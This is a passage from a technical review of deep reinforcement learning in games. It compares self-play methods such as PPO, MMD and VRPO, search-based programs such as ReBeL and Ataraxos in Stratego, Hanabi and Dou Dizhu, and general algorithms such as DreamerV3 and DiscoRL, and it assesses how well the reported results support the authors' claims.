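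The study has several limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Four of the five games are very similar. Players secretly place pieces on a 3×3 board, there is no chance, and the only reward comes at the end. The fifth, Liar's Dice, adds chance and private dice. The study tested only one algorithm from each rival family, and for fictitious play and double oracle it used the original versions from 2016 and 2017, although dozens of variants exist. All the algorithms seemed likely to improve with training beyond 10 million steps. The researchers did not expect the ranking or the best entropy coefficients to be the same in every game of this kind.

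The search also favoured the policy-gradient methods. It centred their entropy coefficient on 0.05, a value from Sokota and colleagues' experiments on two of the same games, whereas NFSP's defaults came from Leduc poker. But this cannot explain ESCHER's poor results, because most of ESCHER's defaults came from Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger Dark Hex board.

### Mixed results in other games

Later experiments agree only partly. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) models a takeover battle as a three-round auction with about 6,655 states. PPG came within 0.0007 of equilibrium, and PPO did well but varied between runs. A more basic policy-gradient method stalled about 0.37 from equilibrium, so policy-gradient methods don't all work equally well. NFSP started 1.83 away and was still 1.16 away after 300,000 games. These scores are for averages of late policies, which are easier to bring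 close to equilibrium than a single final policy.

Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) found less support for plain PPO in *BluffJAX*, a collection of ten fast game simulators. In Kuhn poker, PPO was clearly better than random play but tended to oscillate. In both Kuhn and Leduc poker, a version of NFSP that used PPO to learn its best responses was less exploitable than plain PPO. Such small games may be an unfair test of deep learning. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in them depends on precise probabilities at a few recurring positions, while success in a large game depends on sensible play in millions of positions that the agent has never seen.

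Reddi and colleagues used only combinations with NFSP in their larger games, so those results provide little evidence about plain PPO. In two-player hold'em, the combinations usually lost to ReBeL, which adds search to learning, despite training on twice as many samples. They also failed to break even in Bluff, where players lie about the cards they discard, and in Kemps, a team game in which partners must invent a secret signal. Many of those games ended in a draw when time ran out.

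The randomness that prevents cycling can also hinder learning. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents on a simple two-player fighting game. Its strongest directional attack requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive steps, then releasing it while moving forwards or backwards. A random player does this about once in 100,000 attempts. Even an agent that knows the move but has a 10% chance of slipping at each step would complete the 15 steps only about a fifth of the time. Almost none of the trained agents used the attack, and a larger entropy bonus might make it even harder to learn.

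In the same game, PPO was about as exploitable as a method that trains against a pool of past opponents, but it lost to that method in direct matches. The researchers tuned all the methods only lightly and estimated exploitability by training attackers.

A different magnet might reduce the need for randomness. *EMAgnet* (2026) keeps PPO close to a moving average of its own weights and reports lower exploitability than with a uniform magnet in all but one test game. In the fighting game, however, this version was the most consistently exploited of the four methods, even though it beat ordinary PPO in direct matches.

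### Less noise in the learning signal

Fan and Farina identified another problem, which tuning the entropy coefficient cannot remove. PPO needs to know an action's *advantage*, its expected return $Q(s,a)$ minus the expected return $V(s)$ of the policy as a whole. It usually estimates this from sampled games with *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). For a game without discounting, the estimate at step $t$ is

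$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big[\, r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k}) \,\big]$$

Each bracket is the surprise at one later step, which is the reward plus the change in expected return. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later surprises.

In matching pennies, the first player might secretly show heads before the second chooses at random. Heads and tails are equally good for the first player, so the true advantage of heads is 0. But with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is +1 whenever the second player happens to show heads and −1 otherwise. The critic's values are already exact here, so a better critic would not reduce this noise, which comes from the second player's random choice. In a solo problem such noise tends to fade as the policy settles on the best actions, but at an equilibrium the players must keep choosing at random.

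Fan and Farina's fix is *variance-reduced policy optimisation* (VRPO). Its critic estimates the value of every action, and during training it sees the hidden information. The new estimate is

$$\hat A_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big[\, r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+k+1}) - Q(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \,\big]$$

Once the second player has shown heads, $Q$ already equals +1, so the reward of +1 matches it and the estimate is exactly 0. An imperfect critic replaces the sampling noise with its own errors. Fan and Farina prove that this is an improvement if the critic is accurate enough. The method adds between 4% and 9% to training time.

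With the same learning schedule for every method, VRPO had the lowest exact exploitability in all three test games.

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| MAPPO | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| PPG | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
| MMD | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| VRPO | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

VRPO is 17% to 36% below the best rival here, consistent with the paper's claim of more than 15%. But the comparison uses a starting penalty of 0.1, which is VRPO's best value, while most of the others do better with 0.05. If each method uses its best value from the paper's test of this penalty, VRPO's lead shrinks to 3% to 14%. The new estimate still seems to help, but by less than the paper claims.

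Fan and Farina also trained VRPO on Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play against a "landlord". VRPO beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average of 0.15 points per game over 100,000 deals, where a basic win is worth 2 points to the landlord and 1 to each peasant. In two-player no-limit hold'em, it won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against Slumbot, a strong poker program. The margin of error was 19 thousandths, and Fan and Farina do not call the win decisive. In both games, they made the trained policy less random before testing it, because the penalty leaves some probability on bad moves, such as betting everything at the start of a hand.

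### A real-time strategy game

The most striking success of plain self-play is in the online strategy game Generals.io. Two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23×23 cells, see only their own territory and the cells next to it, and win by capturing the opponent's "general". Both move every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network of 15 million weights with PPO for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self, without learning from human games, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

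Early in training, the agent moves at random and almost never finds a distant general, so the researchers had to help it by first placing the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and then increasing the distance in stages. They also trained on only the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, which halved the time per round of training. The policy they entered in competition used a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds. After the early rounds, this averaged network beat the latest one in about 59% of games.

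The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learned program that had used human replays, extra rewards and a population of opponents. A connection failure caused the one loss. These results show that elaborate training against past opponents is unnecessary for beating the best humans at this game. They do not measure exploitability, since nobody trained an opponent to attack the agent.

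### Which kinds of problem does this evidence cover?

Rudolph and colleagues suggest that one simple policy-gradient method might serve as a universal algorithm for deep reinforcement learning in games, though they call this an aspiration. They point to PPO's success in cooperative games and MMD's in zero-sum ones. Together with PPO's record on solo problems, this is good evidence that one family of learning rules can be competitive with other methods in all three categories. It is weaker evidence that the same settings would work in all three, because the best entropy coefficients in the zero-sum games were at least five times the usual defaults for solo problems.

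There is much less evidence for team games. Dou Dizhu is a promising case, but Fan and Farina measured success only against existing programs. The failure in Kemps suggests that inventing a private signal is still difficult. None of these experiments tests a mixed-motive game such as Diplomacy. The Generals.io simulator could support a more direct comparison because the same rules also allow two-against-two and free-for-all games, but Straka and colleagues have so far trained agents only for one-against-one play.

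## Can learning plus search reach the top in adversarial, cooperative and team games?

Policies trained with PPO normally pick each action directly from the network's output. Some programs also *search*, which means that before each move they simulate what might follow each candidate action and use the results to improve on the network's choice. Self-play combined with search produced many of the best-known successes in games. Researchers have gradually extended this approach from Go to solo problems, poker, cooperative games and team games, and the main obstacle was hidden information.

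### Games without hidden information

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from self-play alone. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move in training, *Monte Carlo tree search* runs 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, then uses the network's estimate for that position to revise the values of the moves that led there. The network learns to predict the search's choice and the result of the game, which makes later searches stronger and gives the network better examples to learn from.

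AlphaZero beat the best previous chess and shogi programs, which relied on hand-written knowledge of their game. It used the same learning rule for chess, shogi and Go, but separate weights for each. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

AlphaZero also needs the rules of the game to simulate moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) removed this requirement and extended the method to solo problems. Its program, MuZero, learns to predict the rewards, good moves and results that would follow a sequence of actions, and uses those predictions to search. This makes search possible in Atari games, where the program receives only the screen images. MuZero also trained a new network for each game, and its search did not handle opponents with hidden information.

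Learning plus search is still producing new results in both categories. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) report in *The 2025 Computer Olympiad* that a single program, Athénan, won nine gold medals at that tournament for game-playing programs. Kaneko (2026), in a Japanese article for the games site AUTOMATON, describes AlphaDefect, which plays the solo card game Slay the Spire 2 by combining reinforcement learning with lookahead. It wins about 80% of its attempts at "Ascension 10", which was long the game's highest difficulty.

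### Why secrets make search difficult

Every chess position has a definite value under perfect play, so a search can look a few moves ahead and rely on the network's estimates for the rest. With hidden information, the value of an action can depend on how often the player chooses it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. At equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2, and every action is worth 0. A player who looks one move ahead using these values therefore has no reason to prefer the equilibrium to always playing rock, which an opponent could beat every time.

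A common shortcut in games with hidden information is to guess that information, search as if everyone could see it, and average the results over many guesses. This overrates plans that depend on knowing what is hidden. Suppose a player can take 0.8 points for certain or enter a room with two doors, one of which hides a prize worth 1. In every guess, the search treats the prize's location as visible, so it values the room at 1 and prefers it to the certain 0.8. The room is actually worth 0.5, because the player won't know which door to open.

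ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, instead converts a game with hidden information into a strategically identical game without secrets. In a simple card game, for example, two players might each hold one of 52 cards and choose to fold, call or raise. In the converted game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which takes 156 numbers, and the referee chooses an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then calculate how likely each player is to hold each card. Those two sets of 52 probabilities, together with the public moves, form a *public belief state*. Because the converted game has no secrets, every public belief state in a two-player zero-sum game has a definite value, which a network can learn to estimate.

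ReBeL learns these values through self-play and uses CFR for its search. But in real play opponents do not announce their policies, so the program has to assume one, and a small error can make it easy to beat. If it assumes 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors, always playing paper is one best reply, but that loses to scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping its search after a random number of rounds and assuming that both players follow the policies from that round. The individual policies may be poor, but on average they are close to equilibrium. Brown and colleagues proved that with accurate value estimates this method approaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

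In two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by an average of 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. In small versions of Liar's Dice, ReBeL's exploitability was about 0.02. CFR run on the whole game did better, reaching 0.002 or less in the same number of iterations, but it has this advantage only in games small enough to traverse in full.

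In games without hidden information, ReBeL becomes an algorithm much like AlphaZero, but Brown and colleagues did not test it on such games. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) tested a related algorithm on games with and without hidden information. Student of Games alternates between CFR updates on a small search tree and simulations that extend the tree where play is most likely to go. The researchers proved that it too approaches perfect play as computation grows and its value estimates improve.

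In chess, Student of Games was stronger than the specialist program Stockfish 8 running on four processor threads for one second per move, but weaker than AlphaZero. In Go, it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that its generality makes it weaker here, since Monte Carlo tree search is probably more efficient than CFR in games without hidden information. In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 45 for ReBeL. It did best in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly invisible fugitive across London, winning 55% of its games against the best existing program, which relies on the guessing shortcut and searched far more of the game.

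Both algorithms have to keep a probability and a value for every hidden situation consistent with the public information. That is feasible in hold'em, where a player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, so two players require 2,652 probabilities. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways. A computer processing a billion arrangements per second would need over a million times the age of the universe to go through them once.

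Researchers have since found at least two ways around this obstacle. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) introduces a search that does not start from every situation the public information allows. Its program, Obscuro, is the first to beat the best humans at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Schmid and colleagues had suggested having a network generate a sample of the hidden situations instead. Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, uses this approach.

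### How Ataraxos learns

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which is built around MMD. Ataraxos has three parts: a policy trained through self-play, a *belief network* that estimates the hidden information, and a search that adjusts the policy before each move.

The self-play stage uses PPO with MMD's penalties for diverging from the current policy and from a fixed policy called the magnet. In Stratego, the magnet picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Choosing uniformly among all legal moves would favour scouts, which have more moves available because they can move any distance.

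The main innovation is to reduce the penalty and the step size together. In the earlier matching-pennies example, lowering only the penalty $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.01 makes play spiral outwards. Lowering the step size $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 as well makes play converge again, but the distance from the equilibrium then takes about 14,000 steps to halve instead of 47. Training therefore benefits from starting with a strong penalty and large steps for fast progress, then reducing both for accuracy.

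In Stratego, the penalty that pulls the policy towards the magnet fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over some 42,000 rounds of training. The learning rate, which scales every change to the network's weights, fell from 0.0001 to 0.000005. Sokota and colleagues found that the policy remained underdeveloped if they reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the policy improved fast at first but lost its randomness. It then learned little and was often easy to exploit.

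Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. They train together on the results of the same games, because the first network supplies the second's starting positions. Like the Generals.io program, the move network learns only from the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages. This made each training round about 2.5 times faster. It also improved the final policy, though the researchers do not yet understand why.

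### Search as one more update

After self-play, the belief network learns from games between copies of the finished policy, where every piece's true identity is known. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so it can generate complete arrangements in proportion to how likely they are.

Before each move, Ataraxos draws a sample of these arrangements and tries every legal move on each of them. The move network then plays for both sides for another 39 moves and estimates the result. Ataraxos runs about 1,000 of these simulations in total, so with 20 legal moves, each move gets about 50. It tests every move on the same arrangements so that a lucky sample does not favour one move over another. The simulation also avoids the two-doors mistake, because the network chooses each player's moves using only what that player could see.

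Averaging the results gives an estimated value $\hat q(a)$ for each move $a$. Ataraxos then performs one more MMD update, for the current decision only. If $\pi_\theta$ is the move network's policy and $\rho$ the magnet, the policy it plays is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \big[\, e^{\hat q(a)}\; \rho(a)^{\alpha}\; \pi_\theta(a)^{\beta} \,\big]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

with $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$. This is the earlier MMD formula with a step size of $1/\beta = 50$. Such a large step would be risky in training, where a change at one position affects the network's output at others. Here it affects only one move, and it rests on much better value estimates.

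Suppose there are two moves, the magnet gives them equal probability, and the search values the first 0.05 higher than the second on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the network also gave them equal probability, Ataraxos plays the first move with probability 0.91. If the network gave the first move a probability of only 0.10, the search raises it to 0.57.

This method scales to Stratego because an MMD update needs only the average value of each action. This average can be estimated from a sample, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the sample size and how much the results vary, not on the number of possible piece arrangements. ReBeL and Student of Games instead re-solve part of the game, which requires a value for every hidden situation.

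The drawback of Sokota and colleagues' search is that extra computing time brings limited benefits. They acknowledge that the search can never improve on the network by more than a single update would, and suggest that ideas from Obscuro's search might remove this limit. ReBeL and Student of Games, by contrast, can come closer to equilibrium by searching for longer, provided their value estimates are accurate.

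### Stratego and Barrage Stratego

DeepMind had already tackled Stratego with DeepNash. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented it as having mastered the game. DeepNash used the regularised method R-NaD, without search. It won 42 of 50 games on a website, but according to Sokota and colleagues, most top players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

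Ataraxos played Niemeijer 20 times over three weeks in 2025, winning 15 games, losing 1 and drawing 4. This is a score of 85%, counting a draw as half a win. Niemeijer received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against the program and won two.

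The training run cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and used about one-thirtieth as many games. DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs never played each other.

These matches are strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than any human, but they do not measure how exploitable it is. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) recounts that AlphaZero-style Go programs were already far stronger than human players when people found ways to beat them that would fail against a relative newcomer. Niemeijer had much less opportunity to find such a weakness in twenty games than a program trained to attack Ataraxos would have.

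Barrage Stratego is a faster version with 8 pieces per player. Sokota and colleagues arranged four 50-game series between Ataraxos and three of the four top-ranked players, and Ataraxos won all four. The belief network was not ready when the matches began, so Ataraxos played the first three series without search. It beat Axel Hangg 29 to 17 and Sébastien Crot 36 to 12, but Niemeijer only 26 to 21. It then played Niemeijer again with search and won 31 to 14, although he had already had 50 games to study its style.

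### Hanabi and Dou Dizhu

The highest possible score in Hanabi is 25. With every player searching, Ataraxos averaged 24.654 with two players, 24.863 with three, 24.852 with four and 24.410 with five. Each average covers 10,000 games and is a new record. Training the policy for one version of the game took two days on a single graphics processor. With two players, Ataraxos used about a hundredth of the computation used to set the previous record.

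All the players in these games were copies of one another, so they interpreted each hint the same way. The scores show that Ataraxos can find excellent conventions, which is a different skill from cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

In Dou Dizhu, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou by an average of 0.199 points per game and DouZero, PerfectDou's predecessor, by 0.350, with standard errors of about 0.015. Without search, its policy beat PerfectDou by 0.152. That matches the margin that Zhiyuan Fan and Gabriele Farina, who also worked on Ataraxos, reported for VRPO over the same number of deals. Much of the success in this game therefore comes from good self-play training, with search adding about 0.05 points against PerfectDou.

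Like the Hanabi players, the two peasants were copies of one program, although each saw only its own cards. Dou Dizhu therefore tests whether a team can coordinate through its moves against an opponent, but not whether a player can coordinate with an unfamiliar teammate.

### How much does the search contribute?

Sokota and colleagues tested each policy with and without search. The Stratego figures are Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. The Barrage Stratego score counts draws as half wins.

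| Game | Measure | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Elo rating | 2095 | 2218 |
| Barrage Stratego | Score against Niemeijer | 55% | 67% |
| Hanabi, two players | Mean score (perfect games) | 24.454 (70%) | 24.654 (78%) |
| Hanabi, three players | Mean score (perfect games) | 24.612 (78%) | 24.863 (90%) |
| Hanabi, four players | Mean score (perfect games) | 24.466 (69%) | 24.852 (88%) |
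| Hanabi, five players | Mean score (perfect games) | 23.485 (27%) | 24.410 (58%) |
| Dou Dizhu | Points per game against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |
| Dou Dizhu | Points per game against DouZero | 0.286 | 0.350 |

Search helps in all three categories. In Stratego, it adds 123 rating points, which would correspond to a score of about 67% against the network alone. The real margin may be smaller, because the ratings come from games against a fixed reference opponent, which the researchers warn can exaggerate the gap between two Stratego players. The clearest gain is in five-player Hanabi, where the share of perfect games more than doubled. Scores rose with each additional player who searched, although each player's simulations assumed that the others would follow the network alone.

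The researchers also suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants in Dou Dizhu, but the evidence for this is mixed. Against the network alone, search gained the peasants 0.120 points and the landlord 0.095, but the gap between those gains is well within the margin of error. Against PerfectDou, the landlord gained slightly more than the peasants, 0.051 points to 0.044.

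In Stratego, the search works only if it stays close to the network's policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from that policy by setting $\beta$ to zero, the rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 of the network without any search. In the example with two moves, an estimated lead of 0.05 would then make Ataraxos play the first move practically every time. But the estimates are calculated as if the opponent plays like the move network, so small advantages may not exist against other opponents. ReBeL had a similar problem in rock-paper-scissors, where a tiny error in the assumed policy could lead it to play paper every time.

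The other components matter less. Without the magnet's penalty, the rating was 2174. Replacing the belief network with beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random gave a rating of 2148, so even crude guesses about the hidden pieces seem to provide some of the benefit. A much shorter search, with 200 simulations of 10 moves each, still reached 2169.

### One design, but separate training for every game

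Ataraxos is the best evidence so far that one design can reach the top in two-player zero-sum, cooperative and team games. It supports the earlier claim about a single learning rule, although the researchers varied some details of the rule. It does not support the claims about shared settings or shared weights, because each game had its own networks, training run and settings. Even within Stratego, Sokota and colleagues used separate networks and settings for arranging and moving the pieces, because they considered the two tasks unrelated.

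They did not try a solo problem or a mixed-motive game. The success of MuZero and AlphaDefect makes it plausible that a similar combination of learning and search would work for a lone agent. There is less reason to be optimistic about mixed-motive games, because none of the programs described here had to choose between its own reward and a joint gain.

All four games also have exact rules that a computer can simulate quickly. For Stratego, the researchers wrote a simulator designed to process about 10 million board updates per second, and used it for 163 million games of self-play. The search also needs the simulator to set up each imagined arrangement and play on from there. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their claim of practical usefulness to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Such a simulator would be easy to build for the household robot's card games,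 but for carrying a sofa with its owner, it would have to simulate the owner too. MuZero shows that a program can learn its own model of a game, but Ataraxos does not do this.

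## Can the settings stay the same from one problem to the next?

Ataraxos uses one design in four games, but with different settings in each. In solo problems, researchers have come much closer to using the same settings throughout. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, used one configuration to train a program called DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks. The tasks include Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft.

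### One configuration for 150 solo tasks

DreamerV3 trains three networks: a *world model* that predicts the observations and rewards that follow each action, a critic that estimates the expected return, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from short sequences generated by the world model, not directly from the game. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 does not search before it acts.

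Settings that suit one task often fail on another because the quantities involved differ in size. One game may award 1 point for a success and another 1,000. If a network learns to predict rewards by reducing its squared error, the second game produces enormous errors and therefore enormous updates. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\, \ln(|x| + 1)$$

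which turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. To predict rewards and returns, the networks output probabilities for a row of exponentially spaced values. The size of an update then depends on those probabilities and not on the size of the reward.

The actor also gets a bonus for unpredictability, like PPO's entropy bonus. MMD's penalty has to change with the units of reward, but DreamerV3 keeps its coefficient at 0.0003 in every task and rescales the returns instead. It multiplies the gradient for each action by

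$$\frac{R - V(s)}{\max(1, S)}$$

where $R$ is the estimated return, $V(s)$ the critic's prediction, and $S$ the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. While returns range from 0 to 100, DreamerV3 divides by about 100, so the bonus has the same weight as in a game with returns between 0 and 1. The percentiles keep a few freak results from distorting the scale. The maximum in the denominator prevents the program from scaling small returns up. An agent that has hardly found any rewards sees mostly noise, and amplifying it would drown out the bonus and stop the agent from exploring.

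Images cause a similar problem. Earlier world models needed a strong penalty to ignore irrelevant detail in complex scenes, but a weak one in simple games where a single pixel can matter. DreamerV3 handles both by using a weak penalty and switching off part of the training signal once the model's internal state is predictable enough. Hafner and colleagues removed such techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each helped on average but was critical only in some tasks.

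With these techniques, DreamerV3 matched or beat the best specialised methods in nearly every benchmark, even though many of those methods had been tuned for a particular benchmark. It scored higher than MuZero across 57 Atari games. On 30 three-dimensional tasks, it surpassed two specialised methods that had used ten times as much experience. The main exception was a set of 26 Atari games with only two hours of play each, where a program called EfficientZero held the record. DreamerV3 also beat PPO in every domain, even though the researchers had searched for the single PPO configuration that worked best across all of them. However, PPO ran about ten times as fast as DreamerV3 in a typical comparison.

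Minecraft is the best test of whether the settings carry over to a new problem, because training there takes too long for extensive tuning. With its default settings, DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds without human examples or a sequence of easier training tasks, and it succeeded in all ten training runs. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Scientific American (2025) that training one algorithm for such varied tasks is "a notoriously hard problem".

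Some choices still varied between benchmarks. The researchers changed how often the program reused each piece of experience to suit the amount of play allowed, and ran between 1 and 64 copies of the environment at once. They also made blocks in Minecraft break faster, because a partly random policy would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

None of these benchmarks tests DreamerV3 against or alongside other learning agents. Some Atari games have opponents, such as the other paddle in Pong, but a fixed program controls them. DreamerV3 therefore supports the claim about shared settings only for solo decision making.

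### A learning rule that is itself learned

A more radical way to avoid choosing settings by hand is to let a computer learn the learning rule. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *disco rl*, a web page about their paper in *Nature*. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the *meta-network* replaces the hand-written formula that PPO uses to turn experience into updates.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its updates are useless. Many agents then train with it at the same time, each in its own environment. The researchers calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjust it accordingly and repeat. The agents also output extra predictions with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network learns to use them. Some of these predictions came to reflect upcoming large rewards or how random the policy would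 soon become.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The researchers then kept its weights fixed and used it to train new agents on two unfamiliar benchmarks, ProcGen (games with randomised levels) and DMLab-30 (three-dimensional tasks). A second version, Disco103, also learned from those two benchmarks. The researchers tested both versions on Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The rules worked in environments with very different observations and actions, and rules learned from more, and more varied, environments performed better.

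All of these are solo problems. The discovery process rewarded rules for helping a lone agent improve quickly, but not for preventing the cycling that occurs when two opponents learn at once. DiscoRL might still work in self-play, but these tests provide no evidence either way. Google DeepMind separately used AlphaEvolve to search for better rules for games with hidden information.

### Four games, four sets of settings

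Ataraxos keeps the same design from game to game, but its detailed settings vary considerably. Sokota and colleagues list them all for each game. The table gives the main ones, and its Stratego column covers only the network that moves the pieces.

| Setting | Stratego | Barrage Stratego | Hanabi | Dou Dizhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ for estimating advantages | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | Adam | Muon |
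| Learning rate | 0.0001, falling to 0.000005 | 0.0000215 throughout | 0.00035, falling towards 0 | 0.0004, falling after round 5,000 |
| Strength of regularisation | 0.05, falling to about 0.002 | 0.04, falling to 0.006 | 0.037, falling to 0.030 | 0.1, falling after round 500 |
| Clipping | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02, falling after round 5,000 |
| Policy network | Transformer, 14.7 million weights | Transformer, 6.1 million | LSTM, 5.9 million | Transformer, 1.9 million |
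| Simulations per search | 1,000 of 40 moves | 1,024 of 10 moves | 10,000 to the end of the game | 200 to the end of the game |
| Step size of the search update | 50 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

The *optimiser* is the procedure that uses gradients to change the weights. *Clipping* is PPO's limit on each update. At a setting of 0.2, the training objective stops increasing once a successful action is 20% more likely than it was when the game was played, and at 0.02 the limit is 2%. A *transformer* processes all parts of its input together, while an *LSTM* processes a game step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

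The number $\lambda$ controls how much later surprises count toward an action's estimated advantage. A surprise five steps later counts for 3% of its full size in Stratego, 39% in Hanabi and 77% in Dou Dizhu. In Barrage Stratego, later surprises don't count at all, so the estimate relies entirely on the value the critic assigns to the next position.

The two versions of Stratego show most clearly that a problem's category alone cannot determine its settings. They belong to the same category and have almost the same rules, but the penalty for departing from the current policy was 0.1 in Stratego and 0.001 in Barrage. The network learned from a quarter of the moves in Stratego and half of them in Barrage. The learning rate fell during training in Stratego but stayed constant in Barrage.

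But the table does not prove that shared settings would fail, because Sokota and colleagues report no experiment that trained on one game with another game's settings. Some of the differences may come from convenience, since they took the Hanabi network unchanged from earlier work. A fair test would be to choose one configuration using some of the games and measure how much performance it loses on the others.

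### Why zero-sum games need a different kind of regularisation

Solo and cooperative games always have an optimal policy without randomness, provided that the players remember what they have seen. If the teammates' policies stay fixed, a player who randomises earns an average of what various deterministic policies would earn, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. If each player in turn switches to such a policy, the team ends up with a deterministic joint policy that is no worse than the original.

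This argument fails when an opponent can respond to the whole policy, as in rock-paper-scissors. Hidden information or simultaneous moves cause the failure, not conflict alone. Chess and Go are zero-sum, but a perfect player never needs to randomise in them.

Even a lone agent benefits from regularisation during training because its value estimates contain errors. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, point out that an agent with exact values for its current policy should simply pick the best action. When the values are uncertain, they propose multiplying each action's estimated advantage by

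$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

before the update, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the estimate and $\tau^2$ describes how much true advantages usually vary. If the two are equal, the estimate counts for half. This rule improved overall performance when the researchers added it to existing algorithms for small-board Go, chess, simulated robots and learning from recorded data. The caution fades as the estimates improve, which is appropriate because all of these problems have deterministic solutions.

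In a zero-sum game with hidden information, regularisation must also stop the players' strategies from cycling, and better estimates do not remove that need. Suppose two players learn matching pennies using MMD with DreamerV3's coefficient of 0.0003, and the payoffs are rescaled so that winning is worth 1 more than losing. Near the equilibrium, their strategies spiral outwards if the step size is above about 0.0024. Even with the best step size, 0.0012, the distance from equilibrium takes about 3.9 million steps to halve. DreamerV3 uses a different update rule, but the example shows why a bonus that is ample for a lone agent may be far too small for two opponents.

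Strong regularisation can be just as unsuitable for a solo task. In a long solo task, the right action at some moment might be worth only 0.01 more than the alternative. With a coefficient of 0.05, at the low end of what worked best in Rudolph and colleagues' zero-sum games, the log-odds settle at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the agent picks the right action 55% of the time. With 0.0003 they settle at 33, and the agent almost never picks the wrong one. Rescaling the returns cannot solve this problem, because it accounts for the size of the rewards but not for whether an opponent is adapting to the agent's policy.

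The Ataraxos settings need not contradict this account. The coefficient ends at 0.030 in Hanabi, a cooperative game scored from 0 to 25, and at about 0.002 in Stratego, a zero-sum game with results from −1 to 1. If the Hanabi agents' rewards are the points they score, the final coefficients are almost the same relative to these ranges, at about 0.12% and 0.10%. A zero-sum game does not need a strong penalty permanently. Its policy must stay random where the equilibrium requires it, and the penalty has to be strong enough for the current step size until the policy reaches that equilibrium.

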